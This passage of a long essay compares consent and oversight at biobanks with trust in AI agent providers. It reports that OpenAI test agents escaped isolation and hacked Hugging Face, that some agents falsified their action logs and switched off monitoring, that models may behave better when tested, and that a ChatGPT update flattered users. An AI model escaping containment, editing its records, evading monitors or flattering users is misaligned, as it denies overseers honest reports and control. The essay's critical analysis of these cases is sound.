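UK Biobank banned the institutions involved and closed the platform. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, announced a phased reopening from September, at first without downloads, but the date slipped. Outside security experts had to vouch for the platform, and UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that the public bodies that supply health records also had to be satisfied. According to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), Collins announced on 22 October that an independent firm had confirmed the platform's security, but official approval was still outstanding.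 The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for a users' meeting on 16 December, describes a staged reopening. UK Biobank hopes to check all outputs automatically by early 2027. It estimates that checking them by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that reviewing researchers before they get access is not enough, and that institutions must also stay accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. This matters for broad consent because even if UK Biobank's access committee had judged every study correctly, the data would still have reached the marketplace. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* reports critics' view that little effective oversight is possible over copies that have already left UK Biobank.

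### Two cases in which oversight held

One safeguard did limit the same leak. UK Biobank wanted fuller records from its donors' GPs, and in 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government to keep them off the platform until UK Biobank could check every output. Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the government approved the sharing of GP records and made NHS England legally liable for them. The output checks were still not ready in April, so the new GP records were not on the platform and could not be stolen.

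NHS England could insist on this because UK Biobank needed something from it. The agreement also shows that everyone involved knew about the gap a year before the leak. They restricted access to the GP records but left the rest of the donors' data where it was. No outside body with the same bargaining power was protecting the blood tests and questionnaires that donors had given directly to UK Biobank.

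The Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, is an older example. In 2000 Boston University, which helped to run the study, planned a company that would organise the participants' data and sell access to it. Investors had committed about $20 million. The federal institute that funded the study objected to the privileged access the company would have had. Talks broke down, and the university abandoned the plan within the year. As with the GP records, the body that refused controlled something the project needed and had nothing to gain by agreeing.

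### Weak information or later changes

| Case | What went wrong | Could better information at the start have prevented it? | Who exposed or challenged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havasupai | Research outside the purpose donors understood | Largely | A member of the tribe |
| Iceland | Records to be used without asking | Yes, if the government had also asked for consent | A patient's daughter and the Supreme Court |
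| care.data | Poor notice and objections that had no effect | Partly | Journalists, doctors and campaigners |
| 23andMe | A new owner | Only in general terms | State officials and the ombudsman |
| UK Biobank | Individual records left the platform | No | An anonymous researcher |

In the first three cases, the people in charge knew most of what mattered when they collected the data or planned its collection. Markow could have mentioned schizophrenia, and NHS England could have enclosed an opt-out form. These were ordinary failures to inform people or ask them, and the usual remedies for consent would have helped a great deal.

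In the last two cases, unlike the earlier ones, people could not have known the relevant facts when they signed up. Someone who joined 23andMe in 2012 could not have learned who would buy it in 2025, because the buyer did not exist yet. A UK Biobank donor in 2008 could not have read about the weaknesses of a platform that opened in 2021. A form could have warned both of them that companies fail and data leak, and 23andMe added such a warning in 2022. But the warning would only have told customers that a sale was possible, without giving them any say in it.

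The institutions could eventually foresee these events, even though the donors could not. UK Biobank knew in 2024 that nobody was checking researchers' results files. 23andMe had three months between its bankruptcy filing and the judge's decision to ask its customers for consent. Contacting people quickly was possible, since UK Biobank emailed about 313,000 donors in four days once it had to. But if 23andMe had asked, it would have lost the data of everyone who did not reply, leaving less for its creditors to share. That gave the company a reason not to ask, but it gives us little reason to think that customers had already consented.

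The later cases therefore support stable terms and new consent for important changes more than they support longer consent forms. They also suggest that an outside check works best when it can stop the institution, as the funder did in Framingham, rather than only advise a judge. An AI agent's provider can likewise be sold or relax its security long after a household signs up.

UK Biobank is the hardest case for anyone who hopes to judge an institution from outside. It was a charity with published rules, ethics approval, real sanctions and a right to withdraw. A careful donor would have had good reason to trust its aims, and nothing in the April leak shows that this trust was misplaced. But the donor would have had much less reason to trust its data security, which required different skills and was hard for most outsiders to inspect.

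### The cases nobody hears about

All five cases are well known because something went publicly wrong, so we can't tell from them how often trusted institutions fail. A committee that turns down a bad request seldom makes the news, and neither does a biobank that writes to its donors before changing a rule. More than 22,000 researchers have used UK Biobank's data, by Rocher and Morley's count, and most of them may have kept every promise they made. There may also be unnoticed leaks, since UK Biobank learned of this one only because a stranger wrote to it.

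A missing safeguard is also easy to find once a failure is public, but its absence may explain less than it seems to, because many biobanks that never had a scandal may lack it too. A better test would record the safeguards at every biobank in a country and count the promises each one broke over the next ten years, using auditors who did not wait for a tip-off.

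## Whether the institutions behind AI agents have earned trust

Few households have let software spend their money for more than a year or two, so nobody has a long record of how often the providers of AI agents break their promises. Some evidence still exists on each of the conditions for warranted trust, most of it about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many other companies also use in their products. If a household manages its insurance with a small firm's AI agent that runs on one of these models, it has to trust both the firm and the model's developer, because either can change how the agent behaves.

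### Money and control

Users can learn something about a provider's interests from how it charges. In September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy goods inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee for each completed purchase. OpenAI said the fee did not affect which products ChatGPT showed. A shopper who sees one list of products can't tell whether this is true, but an auditor could compare how often ChatGPT shows similar products from merchants who pay and merchants who don't.

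Investors also put pressure on these companies to grow. Fortune (2026) reports that Google owned roughly 14% of Anthropic and committed up to $40 billion more in April, $30 billion of which depended on milestones. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets. In October Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz's commentary on the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion it had in hand. A company with commitments this large has good reason to keep its customers for decades, which is Hardin's ground for trust, but it also has a reason to release an update on time when the tests are inconclusive.

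Anthropic has tried to limit what investors can demand. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and Anthropic says the trustees are insulated from any financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the seven founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders therefore cannot replace directors who give up profit for safety. They would also find it hard to sue those directors, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public mission against profit.

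The trust has less control than its majority suggests. It fills four of the seven board seats, but 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject its choice for one of the four and let employees decide. The trust therefore controls three seats outright, the founders have three, and employees may fill the last. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

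Outsiders have also found the trust hard to examine. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the agreement governing it was still not public on 7 October 2026. A paper that Fortune described in June considered Anthropic's design better than OpenAI's but noted that a large enough majority of investors could end it. The paper predates the October filing, which sets no end date for the trust's share.

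A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI and is responsible for its mission. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign website, only two of the foundation's eleven directors do not also sit on the company's board. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined in September 2026 because an agreement with California's attorney general required another outside director within a year. The campaigners consider this the bare minimum, but an official outside the company was able to require it.

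Neither company's structure makes anyone responsible for individual households. Anthropic's trustees must balance stockholders' interests against the public good in decisions that reach far beyond the company. They include a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, a national security expert and a physicist. They may do this well, but no trustee is responsible for checking whether an agent still keeps a family's flood insurance after last month's update.

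### What outsiders can learn about models and agents

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored thirteen AI developers out of 100 for what they disclosed about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the researchers also changed the criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The scores measure disclosure, so a company could do well by publishing alarming test results in full, though that would still be better for the household than publishing nothing.

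Agents are harder to judge than the models they run on. The 2025 AI Agent Index examined thirty widely used agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no published outside testing for 23. Some of those companies may have run tests without publishing the results, but even a careful user can't distinguish them from companies that ran none. Private testing, however thorough, therefore gives users little reason to trust a developer.

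Access for outside evaluators is improving. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept evaluators who work inside the company, though it will not slow its development unless the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators who stay for months could see how the company handles an inconvenient result, which no one can learn from published scores. The household would still need to know whether the evaluators may publish their findings and whether anyone has to act on them.

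### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities escaped an environment meant to isolate them. Hundreds of them then broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, and that OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data. The agents ran on experimental models and had a task that rewarded hacking, so the attack is weak evidence about how an AI agent handling insurance would behave, but better evidence about how a leading company notices a failure and what it lets outsiders see.

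OpenAI invited METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in its data. They received more than a thousand unredacted records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

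OpenAI set the dates METR investigated and could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. METR could say whether the removals mattered, and it stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another attack. METR did not see OpenAI's report on the incident before publication and did not check its claims.

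These terms are better than those of many audits, since the researchers got more data when they asked for it and published findings that embarrassed their host. But METR admits to a non-financial conflict of interest. It depends on good relationships with AI companies, and it knew that its report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. These concerns affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Ethics committees that rely on research institutions for funding and training are in a similar position.

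METR also found that some agents had worked out how to make their records show a different command from the one they ran, which is a problem for anyone who audits agents. It found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. The three people investigating also had far more material than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that METR itself describes as often unreliable.

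A household that disputes its agent's switch to a new insurer would want to see the agent's log. If the agent can edit that log, the household needs records that the agent can't edit, such as the bank's list of payments and the insurer's copy of the application. These would show what the agent did, but not which other policies it had rejected.

According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst, ideally with independent researchers conducting or at least reviewing the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. The proposal would help, but a company could still decline to take part. Airlines, by contrast, cannot refuse a government crash investigation, and passengers benefit from this without having to judge whether an airline is honest.

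### What companies disclose

Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI decided which ones to publish, and outsiders learned the total only because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was investigating. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and publishing every minor one might make the serious ones harder to notice.

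California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days after it happened, and that it had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. UK Biobank also learned about its leak from an outsider. Bonta further alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on Bonta's allegations.

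According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. Some of the evidence against OpenAI does come from the company itself. In October it reported that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If only candid companies are sued, others may look less hard for problems. A legal duty to report would reduce this risk, because companies would then be penalized for silence too.

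Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the definition covers matters such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. If an update made an agent drop flood insurance for 3,000 families, the provider would not have to report it under this law. By contrast, a biobank that lost 3,000 donors' records would usually have to tell a data protection regulator.

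### What failures cost

Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. Whether this penalty deters anyone may depend on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents counted as one, the penalty would be $400,000, the same as METR's estimate of the value of the free computing it used. If the court instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion.

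Other states have sued over ChatGPT's conversations with users. Boone counts at least eight lawsuits alleging that the chatbot harmed children or gave dangerous advice. Florida's suit relies on several legal theories, including negligence, deceptive trade practices and strict liability, under which a company can be responsible for harm even if it was careful (PPC Land, 2026). These cases may clarify what AI companies owe the public, but they will take time, and a penalty paid to a state does not compensate a user for damage.

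A family that loses money through its agent has several possible claims, all uncertain. It will often have to honour a contract the agent made, since American states' electronic transactions laws let software make a binding agreement even if no person reviewed it. It could then try to recover the loss from the provider. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling helps a family whose agent made a false statement, but it helps less if the agent merely chose badly, because the family may then have to show that the provider was careless.

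New European product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can hold its maker responsible for a defective update without proof of carelessness. But they do not cover purely financial losses. A family could claim for a damaged floor if an agent turned off the heating in January and the pipes burst, but the rules probably would not help if the agent had instead cancelled the insurance policy that would have paid for the floor.

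A British family might do better under older rules, because firms that arrange insurance generally need authorisation from the financial regulator, and their customers can take complaints to a free ombudsman who can order compensation. An AI agent that signs policies closely resembles a broker. But a company that sells a general-purpose agent may argue that it only supplies a tool and the customer arranged the insurance. If regulators accept that, two families could suffer the same loss, and only the one that used a specialist AI insurance agent could take its complaint to the ombudsman.

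### Changing models and promises

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. To its credit, OpenAI later explained that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Users noticed the flattery because it was on their screens. They would have been much slower to notice if an AI agent buying their insurance had started to treat hotel costs after a flood as unimportant, and they might even have preferred that version because it saved them money.

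Companies have also weakened their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some of its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it made little sense to stop alone while others carried on. This may be a sound argument about competition, but users can place little reliance on a promise that depends on what competitors do. Neither company asked its customers to agree to the change.

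THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) describes Microsoft's draft code for its models, published in September, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If a bank blocked a household's large transfer, for example, the household would want its agent to stop rather than try ten small ones. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

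Even a final version would be a company's instructions to its own software. Microsoft could revise them, and a customer whose agent broke them would not necessarily have a legal claim. "Human control" also leaves open which human is in control when the household and the provider want different things, such as when the household wants to leave and the provider wants to keep its fees.

Customers can leave a provider more easily than they can influence its terms. They can usually cancel a subscription within minutes, and European data protection law entitles them to a portable copy of personal data they have provided. That right probably does not cover conclusions the provider has drawn about them. A family could take its old policies to a competitor, but perhaps not the agent's notes on why it rejected nineteen others.

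### What consent permits in European law

European law already limits what companies can do with a person's consent to automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision if the person explicitly consents, if a contract with them requires it, or if another law authorises it. But a person who has explicitly consented can still give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Britain relaxed its version of the rule in 2025 but kept similar safeguards.

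This is a sensible way to treat consent under ignorance, because the person can accept an automated decision without giving up the means of correcting it. But the rule fits an insurer that uses AI to reject a claim better than it fits the household's own agent. The insurer decides something about the claimant, while the agent decides on the family's behalf, and the family may be able to overrule it anyway.

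In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what companies must explain about automated decisions (case C-203/22). An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

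The operator of a language model may be unable to describe the principles its model actually applied, but it can change one fact and run the model again. If an agent rejects an insurer in 900 of 1,000 runs when the file mentions an old flood claim, and in 200 when it doesn't, the claim clearly affects its decision. The family could then check whether the record of the claim was correct. The test would not show why the claim mattered, and it would miss any influence that nobody thought to vary. Even so, it is far more than most users get now, and it does not depend on progress in interpretability.

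The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation. These duties were due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but that year European lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027. The delay matters less to the household because the act's list of high-risk uses includes credit checks and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not shopping for home insurance. The act can therefore take full effect without requiring anyone to review the agent that manages a family's policies.

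Rights like these also offer little protection without an authority to enforce them. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a chest X-ray without any clinician reviewing the result. Patients are not told that software read the image or how often it is wrong, and they have no formal way to ask for a human opinion. In the paper's review of African countries' laws as of 2024, none had put formal AI regulation into effect. The software may still save lives where there is no radiologist, but that is not a reason to leave patients uninformed, since telling them would take very little effort.

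### A duty of loyalty

Some lawyers want to regulate the relationship between companies and users instead of the technology. Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies that collect personal data should be "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. A fiduciary must act in the client's interest and generally may not profit from the relationship unless the client knows and agrees. For the household, these duties would prohibit secret commissions even if the user had clicked "I agree" without reading the terms.

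Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that such a duty to users might be empty or contradictory. A company's directors already have duties to its shareholders, and a company that sells advertising makes money from habits that a loyal adviser would discourage. They also feared that lawmakers would settle for a vague duty and neglect stronger measures, such as limits on the companies' size or business models. Balkin answered that shareholders are entitled only to lawful profits, so a new duty to users would come first.

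The case for fiduciary duties is stronger for agents than for the social networks that Khan and Pozen mainly had in mind. Unlike a social network, an agent signs contracts in its users' names, and the law already expects loyalty from people who do so, such as brokers and trustees. Public benefit corporations partly address the objection about shareholders, since their directors may put other interests ahead of shareholders'. But the law only permits directors to do this, and it gives customers no right to complain when they don't.

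A duty of loyalty would not make the agent's choices predictable, and a loyal provider could still release a bad update. Someone would also have to discover any disloyalty, and a family that never makes a claim is unlikely to. But the duty would apply whatever the user had understood, which is an advantage over a better consent form. Levinson and Pozen conclude from their survey of American law that reforms to the rules of consent typically fail, by themselves, to protect the weaker party. They want lawmakers to also address the conditions in which people consent.

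### Public confidence

Many people doubt both AI companies and the authorities that are supposed to control them. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Most of the AI experts Pew questioned, some of whom have seen how the companies work, shared these doubts.

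When Pew surveyed people in 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. These answers probably reflect people's opinions of the three governments as much as their knowledge of AI rules. Pew also conducted the surveys before the Hugging Face attack and before many households had used an agent.

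Low confidence has not stopped people from using AI. Hundreds of millions use chatbots every week, and some of them must be among the doubters. They may consider finding a recipe or drafting an email too trivial to need much trust.

### A biobank beside an agent provider

The table compares a biobank that follows the best practices described earlier with a typical provider of consumer agents in late 2026. No real biobank meets every condition, and some providers do better than the table suggests.

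| Condition | A well-run biobank | A typical agent provider | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned interests | Covers its costs and has no shareholders | Needs to grow and may earn fees from sellers | Degree |
| Independent checks | Needs approval from an ethics committee it cannot dismiss | Chooses its evaluators and their terms | Missing institution |
| Disclosure of failures | Reports breaches to donors and a regulator | Publishes the incidents it selects | Degree |
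| Sanctions and compensation | Faces regulators and can lose its access to records | Faces lawsuits, but may not have to repay users | Degree |
| Stable terms | Asks donors again before important changes | Changes models and promises by itself | Degree for notice, missing institution for review |
| Usable exit | Stops future use of samples and data | Lets users cancel, but contracts remain | Degree |

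Existing institutions could close most of these gaps, though companies may resist the cost. A provider could charge a subscription and refuse commissions. Lawmakers could extend incident reporting to serious financial harm and make clear that an agent that arranges insurance counts as a broker, so its customers can complain to the ombudsman.

Nobody, however, reviews changes to an agent on behalf of its users before those changes take effect. An ethics committee does this for a biobank and can refuse a change. METR has the skills to review changes to an agent but cannot delay an update. California's attorney general can demand documents and seek court orders, but he acted after the attack. Anthropic's trust can replace directors but has no duty to examine how a new model handles a family's insurance.

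The independent reviewer that a broad mandate requires could do the same for AI agents. All providers could fund it through a compulsory fee, so that none could punish it for a bad result. The work looks manageable. If twenty providers each released an update every month, and each review took as much effort as METR's visit (at most eighteen working days for one person), the reviews would take up to 4,320 working days a year, or about twenty full-time staff. Standard tests might take less time than an investigation, while disputes over borderline results would take more.

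Providers would object that delay can also be dangerous, since an update may fix a security flaw that thieves are already using. The reviewer could let urgent fixes through and test them afterwards, as long as the fixes gave the agent no new powers. A harder problem is that some models can detect tests and may behave better during them. The reviewer would therefore also have to examine a random sample of real decisions, with the families' permission, and compare them with the test results. If the agent kept flood cover in 99% of the tests but only 90% of real switches, the reviewer could suspend it before most of the affected families needed to make a claim.
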